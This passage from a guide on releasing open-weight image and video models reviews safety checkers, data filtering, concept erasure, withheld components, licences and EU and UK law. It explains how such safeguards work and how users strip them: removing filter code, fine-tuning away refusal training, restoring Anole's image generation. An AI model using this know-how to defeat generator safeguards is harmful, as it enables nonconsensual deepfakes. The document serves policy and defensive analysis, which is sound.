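Once the licences exist, they should have some effect on people with something to lose. A company's lawyers would probably stop it from building a product on FA-LAM, and a university would have a clear rule to cite against a student who used it to mock a lecturer. The teams could also cite the terms when asking a website to remove a harmful version. But the licences would do very little about the misuse that both teams identify. Someone who makes a sexual image of a classmate is already ignoring much stronger rules, and they aren't selling anything, so a ban on commercial use doesn't affect them.

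Both teams could easily improve their safeguard by naming a specific licence, such as one of the AI Pubs RAILs, and putting its text in the same folder as the weights. The licence should forbid depicting real people without their consent. Because FA-LAM is designed to recreate a particular person's head, Hu and colleagues would do better to approve each download by hand, which may be what they meant.

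## Safety filters and filtered training data for image, video and multimodal models

Technical safeguards are meant to make a model, or the software around it, less able to produce harmful material, even for people who don't read or respect its usage restrictions. Their strength depends largely on where the releaser puts them, because people who download a model control only some of those places.

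| Where the safeguard sits | Example | Does it still bind someone who has the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Removing sexual images before training | Partly: the model didn't learn from those images, but users can train it on others |
| Weights | Training the finished model to stop producing nudity | Partly: more training can undo the change |
| Code around the model | A filter that checks each picture before the user sees it | No |
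| A withheld part of the model | Publishing the part that reads images but not the part that makes them | Yes, until somebody rebuilds or replaces the missing part |

Anyone running their own copy of a model can turn off a safety filter that is separate from the weights. The filter still protects people who leave it on, such as a teacher who doesn't want an explicit picture to appear in front of a class.

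### How the Stable Diffusion safety checker works

The standard example of such a filter is the safety checker for Stable Diffusion, the image generator released in 2022. The checker is a separate model. CompVis, the university research group that helped develop the generator, published it as *stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, a 1.22 GB download. Esser, one of the generator's developers, merged the code that loads the checker alongside the generator.

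Boykis (2022) explained the procedure in a blog post, after wondering why the filter would censor dolphins:

1. The generator makes a picture from the user's prompt.
2. Before the user sees the picture, CLIP, the OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions, turns it into a vector (a list of numbers). Pictures with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions.
3. The checker compares this vector with 17 stored vectors, each of which represents an unwanted concept.
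4. If the picture is too similar to any of the 17, the checker blocks it, and the user gets a black image.

The checker measures how closely two vectors a and b point in the same direction by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 if they point in exactly the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Each unwanted concept has its own threshold, which the developers set by hand. The code in Bumblebee, a software library with its own version of the checker, also contains three "sensitive" concepts that make the checker slightly stricter. In Bumblebee's later code, the score for each unwanted concept is:

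score = similarity − threshold + adjustment

The adjustment is 0.01 if the picture matches a sensitive concept and 0 if it doesn't. The checker blocks the picture if any of the 17 scores is above 0.

Suppose a concept has a threshold of 0.200 and a picture has a similarity of 0.195 (both numbers are invented). The score is −0.005, so the picture passes. If the picture also matches a sensitive concept, the score rises to 0.005 and the checker blocks it.

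Developers can make the checker stricter for all pictures by increasing the adjustment value, according to a comment in a copy of the code on Hugging Face. This catches more explicit pictures, but it also blocks more harmless ones, such as pictures of dolphins.

The checker already had a high false positive rate at its original setting, so Schramowski (2023) left it out of the image-editing experiments in *Safe Latent Diffusion*. Schramowski still considered it suitable for warning users and hiding potentially inappropriate images.

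The checker's coverage is hard to judge from its documentation. In CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, most fields, including the licence, contain only "More information needed". CompVis published the 17 vectors without the words they encode. Rando and colleagues worked out in 2022 that the words were all sexual, so the checker was not designed to catch violence or gore.

The checker would also miss many deepfakes. A fake picture of a politician accepting a bribe, for example, resembles none of the 17 concepts. Authors who reuse an existing filter should therefore check that it covers the misuse they are worried about. A nudity filter is a reasonable safeguard for a general image generator, but a weak one for a portrait animator whose main risk is fraud.

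### Filtering prompts

A developer can also check the prompt and refuse to generate anything if it looks harmful. This saves computing time, but prompts are an unreliable guide to pictures. In *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave Stable Diffusion 5,637 prompts from four collections and had three experts label the resulting 8,015 images for nudity, violence and horror. (NSFW means "not safe for work".)

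One collection of prompts came from 4chan, an anonymous message board, and an automated tool rated all of them as highly toxic. Only 23% of the resulting images were unsafe, probably because many of the prompts were offensive opinions that didn't describe anything visible. In another collection, the tool rated only about a tenth of the prompts as highly toxic, but 76% of the images were unsafe. A filter that looks for offensive language would therefore have blocked many harmless images and let through many harmful ones.

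### Removing harmful images from the training data

Filtering the training data avoids the main weakness of a separate filter, because users can't switch on an ability the model never learned. But developers first have to find the harmful images, which is difficult in a collection of billions.

LAION-5B shows how difficult it can be to filter training data. The German nonprofit LAION published the dataset in 2022. It contained nearly six billion links to images on the web, with their captions, and the developers of Stable Diffusion trained the model on parts of it. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than 3,000 entries that it suspected of leading to child sexual abuse material, and outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. LAION withdrew the dataset and reissued it in August 2024 as Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection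 organisations and the Stanford researchers.

That is roughly one link in 2.6 million, so a research group inspecting 10,000 random images would almost certainly have found nothing wrong. Matching against lists of known material works much better, but it can't find abuse images that nobody has reported. The reissue also didn't affect existing copies of the old dataset or models already trained on it.

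Removing such material is right regardless of how it affects the trained model, because the images harm the people in them. A group that releases a list of scraped image links can't answer N/A to the safeguards question just because it doesn't host the images.

Whether cleaner data lead to a safer generator is a separate question, and the evidence for image models is not encouraging. Stable Diffusion 2.1 came from training on data that its developers had filtered for explicit images. Chen and colleagues compared it with version 1.4 using the erasure proportion, which is the share of unsafe images that a safeguard eliminates:

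erasure proportion = (unsafe images before − unsafe images after) / unsafe images before

The newer model produced only about 2% fewer unsafe images across all four collections of prompts. Nudity fell by about 4% overall but rose in three of the four collections.

Data filtering could still work for images despite this poor result. The two versions differ in more than their training data, and software rather than people counted the unsafe images. The developers had also loosened the filter for version 2.1, after the stricter one in version 2.0 removed many harmless pictures of people. The comparison mainly shows that filtering the training data isn't enough to establish that a generator is safe, and that authors who rely on filtering should test the finished model.

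### How long the effect of data filtering lasts

Data filtering has worked better in some language models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reviews experiments in which researchers removed texts about dangerous biology before training, which left the models knowing much less about the subject. Some of this effect lasted through thousands of steps (small adjustments of the weights) of further training meant to undo it. In one experiment, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also discarded many harmless documents.

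Results vary with how the filtering is done and what subject it targets. Filtering was ineffective in a test on gpt-oss, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The review concludes that filtering seems to create lasting safeguards when it removes an entire field of science or engineering, but not when it targets narrow scientific topics or simpler tendencies, such as toxic language.

Filtering nudity out of training images is probably more like filtering out toxic language than filtering out biology. A generator trained on pictures of swimmers, dancers and classical statues has already learned most of what it needs to draw a naked person, so a user has to add little. A user who wants to restore missing knowledge of biology has to add far more. Nobody seems to have tested this comparison directly, so it is only a plausible explanation for the different results.

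Data filtering is even less promising against deepfakes. Any generator that produces convincing faces can learn a new one through an adapter, which is how people made the celebrity variants described earlier. Users can also supply the missing information while the model is running. The same review describes a language model that lacked information about biological threats but could answer questions about them when given a relevant textbook or paper. Similarly, a portrait animator takes the victim's face from a photograph the user provides, so it works even if that face was not in the training data.

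A more drastic option is to remove every picture of a person from the training data. Chen and colleagues mention that the developers of GLIDE, an early OpenAI image generator, did this. It is a large sacrifice for a general-purpose generator, but a research group whose model only has to generate furniture or landscapes loses almost nothing. The group can also truthfully report that the model has never learned to draw people. Users could still train it to do so, but they would have little reason to start from it when better models are available.

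### Changing the weights after training

Retraining a large generator on cleaner data is expensive, so researchers have developed ways to suppress unwanted content in a model that has already been trained. Chen and colleagues tested 13 of these methods and settings on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Some change the model's weights through further training. Others keep the weights fixed and steer the model as it generates an image. At each step, software estimates which changes would bring the image closer to unwanted content, such as nudity, and pushes it in the opposite direction.

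| Method | Where it sits | Unsafe images eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, strongest setting (SLD-Max) | Code | 92% |
| Steering, medium setting (SLD-Med) | Code | 58% |
| Further training against difficult prompts (AU) | Weights | 71% |
| Further training with masked images (MACE) | Weights | 34% |
| Further training with a small adapter (SPM) | Weights | 6% |

Steering is the most effective method, but anyone who has the weights can run the model without it. Chen and colleagues consider it potentially unsuitable for open-source models for that reason. Of the methods that change the weights, the best took about ten hours of training on one processor, which most research groups could manage.

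Stronger suppression also tends to make ordinary pictures worse. The usual measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated pictures with real ones and is lower when they are more alike. On 10,000 everyday captions, the medium steering setting scored 24 and the strongest scored 33. MACE scored 51, so it damaged ordinary pictures more while eliminating far fewer unsafe ones. These results depend on the settings, and MACE did better when the researchers targeted one theme at a time. Even so, authors should measure how much ordinary pictures worsen before they publish a modified model.

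Safety changes to a model's weights may also be undone by further training. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, developers of tamper-resistant methods often report that their models withstand hostile training on thousands of examples. In tests by other researchers, the best methods have withstood only several hundred steps. Ordinary safety training often fails within dozens of steps. Even a safeguard that survives thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes and tens of dollars to defeat. Most of this evidence comes from language models, but it gives little reason to expect image generators to resist much longer.

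Tse and colleagues note that harmless further training can also accidentally weaken safeguards in the weights, so a group that starts from a well-protected base model should still test its own version.

A safeguard of this kind may still be worth having. It doesn't depend on extra software, so it works even when people run the model in an unfamiliar program, and it makes accidental harmful output less common. It is much less useful against someone willing to spend an evening removing it or to download a copy with the safeguard already removed.

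### Leaving out part of the model

Developers can also withhold the part of a model that would do the most harm. Meta did this in June 2024 with Chameleon, a research model that can read and produce both text and images. The public version accepted images but answered only in text. Meta said it was not releasing image generation at that time, and acknowledged that risks remained despite its safety work.

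Within weeks, an outside research group used a modest amount of further training to restore Chameleon's ability to generate images, and published the result as Anole. Chameleon handles words and pictures with the same weights, so the files Meta published still contained much of the ability to make pictures, even though Meta had disabled it.

Withholding the harmful part of a model works better when that part is a separate network. For example, the makers of a portrait animator could release the network that predicts facial movements, so that other researchers can study its predictions, and keep the one that turns those movements into realistic video. But this helps only if users can't easily replace the missing network, and several public animators already turn facial movements into video. If the makers of an ordinary animator withheld that network, they would therefore inconvenience honest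 researchers without preventing much misuse.

A releaser could also publish most of a model and keep a few layers on its own server. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats this as a possible stage before a full release, since nobody can run such a model independently. But attackers can easily reconstruct small missing portions, at least in small models, and how much harder this is in large models is poorly understood. The user's computer must also exchange data with the server at every step, which slows down image generators that build a picture in many steps.

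Releasers could also encrypt the weights they publish, so that users need the releaser's server to prepare each input. Current methods are practical only for models with up to tens of millions of weights. Many research vision models are that small, but few are risky enough to justify running a server for years.

### What FLUX and Cosmos come with

Commercial developers of open-weight generators often combine several of these safeguards and use the licence to support the weakest one. Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image generators, did this in 2025 with FLUX.1 Kontext [dev], a model that edits pictures following written instructions. Its documentation describes filtering the training data, further training to reduce abusive output, and filters in the accompanying code. The non-commercial licence requires users to run a content filter or review the output by hand, and the company may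 ask those who offer the model to others whether they do so.

NVIDIA, a chip maker, released its first Cosmos models in January 2025 to generate video for training robots and self-driving cars. They came with four guardrails. A list of forbidden words and a language model screened the prompt before generation. Afterwards, a classifier checked the video for unsafe content, and another program blurred any faces. Users who bypassed or weakened these guardrails automatically lost their rights under the licence. NVIDIA later allowed users to substitute a similar guardrail suited to their purpose.

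Like other licence terms, these duties matter mainly to companies, which risk losing their licence if they remove the filter.

The face-blurring in Cosmos is a safeguard that fits its model well. A self-driving car has to recognise that somebody is crossing the road, but it rarely needs to see their face. Blurring therefore has little effect on most honest users, while directly hindering anyone who wants to make a fake video of a particular person. A research group that releases a generator of street scenes could do the same with an existing face detector. The same filter would make a portrait animator useless, because that model has to show faces.

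### Filters for models that don't generate anything

The safeguards described so far are mostly for generators, whose output can be harmful to look at. Many low-risk releases are models that classify, segment or encode images, and their output usually contains nothing to block. The galaxy classifier, for example, can only output labels its makers chose, so requiring a safety filter for it would make little sense.

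If a model of this kind can do harm, it is because of what people learn from the output. A filter would have to recognise the user's purpose, and the same outline of a person could come from a surveillance system or from one that counts passengers. The releaser can, however, limit what the model accepts or reports:

| Model | Possible technical safeguard | What honest users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Leave out labels such as ethnicity or sexual orientation | Usually nothing, unless the research is about those labels |
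| Segmentation model | Blur faces before processing the picture | Fine detail on faces |
| Person tracker | Report only counts and movements, without a record of each person's appearance | The ability to recognise somebody who leaves the picture and returns |
| Image encoder | Blur faces in the training images | Some accuracy on tasks that involve faces |

The first and last of these affect the weights, so they still have some effect after somebody downloads the model. The other two are normally in the code and have the same weakness as the Stable Diffusion checker. None of them prevents a user from training the model further for the forbidden task, but the user could usually start from another model just as easily.

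Blurring faces in training data may do surprisingly little harm to a model's accuracy. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang and colleagues obscured the faces in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that researchers use to train classifiers. Overall accuracy at recognising objects fell by no more than about one percentage point. An encoder trained on such images might still be able to match faces, so its makers should test it as described earlier.

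Encoders are the hardest models to filter, because harmless and harmful uses can involve the same operation. The Stable Diffusion checker is an encoder with a short list of stored vectors, and a face-recognition system works the same way, with stored vectors for a list of people. The encoder's output is only numbers in both cases, so a filter applied to it couldn't distinguish the two uses.

A content filter would add work without reducing misuse for most classifiers, segmentation models and encoders, so researchers can reasonably release a low-risk model without one. If the model has a specific risk, such as matching faces, they should look for a way to reduce it by changing the labels, inputs or training data.

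### What research papers promise

Some authors answer Yes to the NeurIPS question on safeguards because of a filter that came with somebody else's model. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that explains what an image classifier has learned. It uses Stable Diffusion to make pictures that the classifier strongly associates with a category, such as "tiger", and language models to describe what the pictures have in common. The tool could show, for example, that a classifier relies on the background instead of the animal.

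They justify answering Yes by saying that they apply the built-in safety checker to discard inappropriate images. This is a sensible precaution, because the tool generates many pictures automatically and people then look at some of them, including 100 participants in one of the paper's studies. The checker protects these people from seeing inappropriate images by accident. Deliberate misuse is unlikely, because somebody who wants explicit pictures has no reason to use a tool for explaining classifiers when Stable Diffusion is available directly.

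Carnemolla and colleagues also state in the checklist that they release no new datasets or models, so N/A would have been the better answer. They could still have mentioned the checker in the justification.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026, *FlashControl*) have a stronger reason to consider safeguards. Their image generator follows both a written prompt and a visual guide, such as an outline sketch or a body pose. It makes a picture in about 0.04 seconds, some 50 times faster than ControlNet, the usual method. They acknowledge that such models lower the cost of producing misleading images, and they plan to release the weights after publication, subject to their company's policies.

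This paper also answers Yes, on the grounds that it "discusses safeguards for responsible release". The safeguards are usage restrictions, watermarking or other provenance tools "when possible", and content filters inherited from the underlying generators. A paper can discuss safeguards without having them in place, and these three would not work equally well.

Watermarking is the least certain of these safeguards because nobody can check that users leave it on. A watermark is a hidden mark that identifies a picture as machine-made. Tse and colleagues point out that people can run open-weight models without the code that adds watermarks, and that modifying a model's weights can remove even a watermark built into them. Watermarks could still help websites label pictures from users who leave them on.

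A more basic problem is that FlashControl may not inherit the filters of its base generators. It has versions based on Stable Diffusion 2.1, PixArt-α and FLUX.2-klein-4B. If the makers of a base generator filtered its training data, some of the effect may carry over to the new weights, although the results for Stable Diffusion 2.1 suggest that it may be small. Any separate filter would be missing unless Nguyen and colleagues included it in their own code. They would have to check each version, since a filter for one base generator is no evidence that the other two have one.

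A team that promises to use a base generator's filter can easily keep that promise by loading the filter by default in its published code. Until it does, answering Yes is premature, as it was for the promised licences.

To make such a promise useful, the authors should name the filter and state which versions of the model it works with. They should also test it on a few hundred harmful and harmless prompts and report how often it misses the harmful ones and blocks the harmless ones. For FlashControl, they would also need to measure how much time the filter adds. An extra 0.04 seconds per picture would halve the model's speed, which is its main attraction, and give users a reason to turn the filter off even if they meant no harm.

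## What the law requires of a released model

Authors who answer N/A on the NeurIPS checklist must still follow the law when they publish their weights. This makes no practical difference for a galaxy classifier, but it can for an image generator, because on 2 December 2026 the EU began to apply a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban can cover a generator even if nobody designed it to produce either.

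### The EU ban

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added the ban to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The amendment came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. One part of the ban covers realistic images, video and audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. This part does not cover cartoonish bodies or nude pictures of no identifiable person. The part on child sexual abuse material also covers wholly synthetic images.

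Most of the legal duties apply to providers, meaning those who develop a system and supply it under their own name, even for free. The law bars them from supplying a system that meets either of two tests.

Under the purpose test, the ban applies if making such material is "the intended purpose of the AI system". The foreseeability test applies regardless of the provider's intentions. If the system's design, training or capabilities make the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification", the provider must have "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" that reliably prevent it, even when people misuse the system in foreseeable ways. The provider must also be able to "correct observed or reported misuse".

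The ban on using a system is narrower, applying only to deployers (the Act's word for users) who set out to make the forbidden material. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting in a purely personal capacity, so a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home is mainly a matter for criminal law, which the ban leaves in place.

National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. Individuals can complain to the authorities or go to court. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission questioned Google, Apple and Meta about "nudification" apps on their services, which suggests that university groups are not its first priority.

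### Which safeguards count

The European Parliament and Council give examples of suitable measures in a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain a law. The examples are meant for all kinds of AI systems, including chatbots that a company runs on its own servers, so some are poorly suited to downloadable weights.

| Measure named in the recital | What it can do once people have the weights |
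|---|---|
| Data cleaning | Still has some effect, unless users train the model further |
| Refusal training | The same |
| Safe prompt design and output controls | Work only in the releaser's own code |
| Runtime prompt guardrails | The same |
| Content classification and filtering | The same |
| Usage restrictions | Bind users legally but can't physically stop them |
| Abuse detection | Very little |
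| Notice and action (a way to report misuse and get a response) | The releaser can take down or replace the file, but can't recall copies |

Providers don't have to adopt every measure on the list, but the ones they adopt must be reasonable for the particular system, match the state of the art, and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material. "Demonstrably" implies that the provider has tested its safeguards, which is demanding for a research group. The list includes licences that forbid malicious use, as a usage restriction, but a licence alone seems unlikely to prevent such use reliably.

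It is also doubtful that a filter outside the weights is enough on its own. Providers have to account for foreseeable ways around their safeguards that need no significant technical modification, and deleting a few lines from a script hardly seems significant. However, lawmakers accepted that a provider's options depend on how it released the system. If people get around the safeguards, the provider has to take corrective measures only where these are reasonable, and the recital mentions open-source releases as a relevant circumstance. This helps a group that can no longer reach people's copies, but it applies to corrections after release and doesn't clearly excuse releasing the model with weak safeguards.

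### A research generator under the ban

Suppose a university group trains a model that edits photographs according to written instructions, to study how well models follow them. The group posts the weights on Hugging Face under the MIT licence, with a short script for running the model. If a user supplies a photograph of a clothed woman and asks for a nude, the model produces a convincing one.

The model doesn't meet the purpose test. It very probably meets the first half of the foreseeability test, since the user didn't have to change anything. The group could hardly call the result a surprise either. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that a European watchdog found in July that seven of nine leading image tools on the site would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt. Without safeguards, the group's release would therefore fall under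 the ban, provided that the Act applies to it, which depends on four further points.

**Whether weights are an AI system.** The ban covers AI systems, and the Act treats models separately. In the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an AI system is a "machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs. A file of weights cannot do this until a program runs it. According to a recital of the original 2024 Act, a model is a component that becomes an AI system when somebody adds further parts, such as a user interface. A group that publishes only weights therefore has a reasonable argument that it has not supplied a system. The argument is weaker if the group also publishes a script that turns a photograph and a sentence into a picture, and it fails if the group offers an online demo. The defence is awkward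 in any case, because it would reward a group for leaving out the code that contains the filter.

**A free download can place a system on the market.** A provider does this by first supplying the system in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not it charges. The Act doesn't define commercial activity. A company that publishes weights to attract customers is probably engaged in it. A university group with no product has a better case that its activity isn't commercial, though a weaker one if a company paid for the work or plans to use it.

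The ban also covers "putting into service", which includes supplying a system directly to a deployer for first use. Commercial activity isn't part of that definition, so a non-commercial release might still be covered. The Act applies to anyone who supplies the EU market, including from outside Europe.

**Research exemptions.** The Act has two exemptions for research. One covers research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, so the group could train its model and run its experiments without violating the ban. This exemption ends when the model is released, so it does not cover the release itself.

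The other exempts systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". It has no exception for prohibited practices, so a release that qualifies is also exempt from the ban on them. The word "sole" makes it harder for the group's release to qualify, because the group developed its model for research but the MIT licence lets anyone use it for anything. A research-only licence with downloads approved by hand would fit the exemption much better. A research-only licence on a file that anybody can download falls in between. Publishing a paper about the model doesn't by itself settle whether the release qualifies.

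**Whether the open-source exemption applies.** The Act also exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they fall under Article 5, which covers prohibited practices, or Article 50, which covers transparency. Openness can justify sparing volunteers some paperwork, because outsiders can inspect the system themselves. The exemption excludes prohibited practices because openness doesn't help a person when someone uses the system to make a fake nude image of them.

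The exception for Article 50 also matters for low-risk generators, because that article requires providers to make AI-generated content recognisable to software. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a press release about the amendment, gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for systems on the market before 2 August. A generator that draws only furniture has almost no potential for the misuse that the ban covers, so its authors could reasonably answer N/A on safeguards. But they may still have to mark its pictures if they place it on the EU market as an AI system.

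### What official guidance has not settled

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices don't cover the new bans, according to Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the new bans and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. Until it adopts a final version, there is no settled official view on when bare weights become a system, when a university's release is commercial, or how good a removable filter has to be.

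It is also unclear how much modification is "significant". Training a model on thousands of new images probably qualifies. Loading somebody else's adapter takes a few clicks, although making it may have taken a lot of work. If loading an adapter is not significant, the developers of almost any open image generator would have to consider adapters that didn't exist when they released it.

Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, reports that if someone deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, the result counts as a new system and that person is liable for it. This would protect the group that released the original from liability for much of what strangers do, but not for what users can do with the unmodified model.

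Campaigners disagree about how far the law should reach. The German organisation AlgorithmWatch supports the ban, but its policy brief, *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), asks lawmakers to spare legitimate uses. According to Köver, the organisation warns that making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse would paralyse independent research and leave the market to a few large companies. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) calls for the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models. The researchers searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found that the sites depicted 50 of them, including 46 women, in deepfake pornography or associated them with it. Only eight of the 50 appeared in manipulated images that were still online. The study is better evidence of the harm than of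 how much open-weight models contribute to it, because it doesn't show which models people used.

Because it is uncertain whether the ban applies, a group with a photo editor like this one would be wise to assume that it does. The group could remove nudity from the training data, train the finished model not to produce it, turn on a filter by default, and give an address for reports of misuse. It should then test the model on photographs of adults who have agreed to the testing. It must not test for child sexual abuse material by trying to generate it, because producing such material is a serious crime. The European Parliament and Council allow for legitimate safety testing, but only where national law provides a defence.

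### General-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission's guidelines set the rough threshold for these models at 10²³ computing operations during training. A processor that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 32 years to reach that threshold, so most research groups never train such a model from scratch.

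Providers of general-purpose models can get lighter duties under the EU's AI Act by releasing their models openly. The CADE Project's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* lists the conditions: a free and open-source licence, no monetisation, and public weights, architecture and usage information. Providers who meet them don't have to prepare the technical documentation otherwise required for authorities and for companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, but neither is a safeguard against misuse. Models that pose "systemic risk", a category for the most capable ones, don't qualify for the lighter duties.

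A group that modifies another group's general-purpose model may become the provider of a new model, particularly if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Training an adapter normally takes a tiny fraction of that, but the threshold has no bearing on whether the resulting system falls under the ban.

Releasing nothing is the soundest reason to answer N/A on the checklist, but *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may still apply to models that companies never release publicly.

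### The United Kingdom

Britain has chosen criminal offences that depend more on a tool's intended purpose. *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 72* (2026) will make it an offence in England and Wales "to make or adapt a thing for use for creating" child sexual abuse images. An adapter trained for that purpose easily fits this description, but a general image generator that a stranger later misuses fits it much less well, because nobody made or adapted it for that use.

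Parliament has passed this offence, but in late August 2026 the official copy of *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Part 5* (2026) still marked it as "prospective", meaning not yet in force. A related offence, in *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 99* (2026), covers making or supplying generators of fake intimate images. It appears to be further along, because its official copy has no such mark and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on it in October.

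### Foreseeable outcomes and authors' own judgement

Authors judge their own model's risk on the NeurIPS checklist. Under the EU's foreseeability test, an authority or court can run the model and ask whether a reasonable provider would have expected its output. A sincere belief that the risk was low is no defence if a plain prompt shows otherwise.

The argument that a model adds little to existing risk also counts for less, because the foreseeability test doesn't compare the model with existing tools. If twenty public models can be used to undress people in images, the same misuse of a twenty-first is just as foreseeable, and its provider needs safeguards too. The other twenty might affect which measures a court considers reasonable, but they also make the misuse easier to foresee.

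The ban is otherwise much narrower than the checklist question, because it covers only two kinds of material. The table compares the ban and the question for three releases.

| Release | NeurIPS question on safeguards | EU ban |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxy classifier | N/A | Doesn't apply, since the model makes no images |
| Photo editor that can undress people but is no better than free ones | Arguably N/A, because it adds very little | Can apply, unless the editor has adequate safeguards |
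| Portrait animator that shows only talking heads | Yes or No, because of the risk of fraud | Probably doesn't apply |

The makers of the portrait animator could therefore comply with the ban without doing anything about fraud. Other laws may still protect the people in the videos, since the ban does not affect national rights to image, privacy and dignity.

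## How release norms for foundation models are argued over

The law covers only a few questions about releasing a model. Developers decide the rest themselves, partly by following release norms, which are shared expectations about what to publish, to whom, and after what checks. A developer that breaks a norm can lose its reputation, its partners or a place at a conference, but it isn't fined.

Most proposed norms concern foundation models, which others adapt to many tasks. Examples include the language model GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2, but not a galaxy classifier. Many vision papers fall near the boundary because they come with an adapter for someone else's foundation model or a modified copy of it.

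### From GPT-2 to a review board

The debate grew quickly in 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages. It published smaller versions first and held back the largest while it watched how people used them. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) lists this staged release and the 2020 NeurIPS impact statement as early experiments in responsible publication.

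The Partnership, a nonprofit whose members include companies and universities, proposed that authors think about consequences in proportion to what their paper contributes. A team that makes face recognition slightly more accurate could write a short statement and cite someone else's full discussion of surveillance, while a team with a major new technique would have to write a full discussion of its own.

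Partnership on AI acknowledges two weaknesses in this rule. Authors may play down their contribution to avoid the work, and a small improvement can be the one that makes a harmful technology practical. The Partnership therefore also wanted conferences to set up a separate risk review, with experts from several fields. If a paper seemed dangerous, the reviewers would look for a way to publish it anyway, such as removing details or giving the code only to vetted people. They would not rely solely on the authors' account of the risks, since that would punish the most candid authors.

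Partnership on AI says on the web page for its publication norms project that publishing as openly as possible is probably the responsible choice in most cases. It suggests that reviewers identify low-risk work quickly and let it through.

Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford (2022) wanted release norms to develop from decisions about individual models. *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release* proposed a review board for foundation models. A developer would announce which models it was willing to share, and a researcher would submit two or three pages on the planned study, the access it needed and its risks. At least three board members, including the developer, would review the proposal and make a recommendation. The developer would have the final say, but everyone would be able to see when it had gone against the board's recommendation.

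The board would have helped outsiders study models that companies kept private. It would have had little influence on a team that posted its weights publicly, because everyone already had access to them. Liang and colleagues argued for caution in general, because a policy suited to the models of 2022 might not suit later ones. They did not set a separate rule for low-risk models.

These proposals already treated release as more than a choice between open and closed. In 2023, Irene Solaiman turned this idea into a scale that runs from access through the developer's server to fully downloadable weights, with gated and researcher-only access in between. Tse and colleagues use this scale in their framework for Concordia AI and Z.AI.

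### Green, yellow and red zones

In that 2026 framework, Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones according to the risk that remains after the developer has taken precautions.

| Zone | Remaining risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if others modify the model | Releases the weights in full, with basic safety practices, documentation and a way to learn of problems from feedback |
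| Yellow | Tolerable only with further measures by the developer and hosting platforms | Releases in stages, or only to certain users |
| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a red line in a field such as cyberattacks or biological weapons | Suspends the release and evaluates the model again |

The developer chooses the zone by weighing where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how well society can withstand the harm. A model crosses a threshold when the risk from the first three factors exceeds what society can withstand. The same weights could therefore be too risky this year and acceptable next year if defences improve.

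Tse and colleagues attach no scores or weights to the four considerations and instead call for a "holistic judgment". This avoids false precision, but two honest developers could put the same model in different zones, and a developer that wants to publish has some room to reach the answer it prefers.

The yellow zone is the hardest to manage because many of the usual controls stop working once the developer publishes the weights. Tse and colleagues give Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 as an example of how to proceed. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then more users got access through Z.AI's servers, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. If a developer learns after publication that a model belongs in the red zone, it can only warn others and help them prepare.

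The framework covers only general-purpose models near the frontier, meaning close to the most capable models of the day, so a galaxy classifier isn't in the green zone. Tse and colleagues wanted to avoid burdening everyone else. They rely on self-governance by industry and the open-source community for other models, apart from a simplified evaluation they suggest for those well below the frontier. The green zone's requirements would be light for most research models even if they applied. A group could meet the feedback requirement, for example, by putting an address for reports on the download page and reading what arrives.

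### Openness in proportion to evidence

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed tiers of access that depend on testable safety criteria. AI safety institutes, mostly government bodies that test advanced models, would develop the thresholds and test methods with experts in fields such as biology. Developers would then have to assess every model against the current standard before release.

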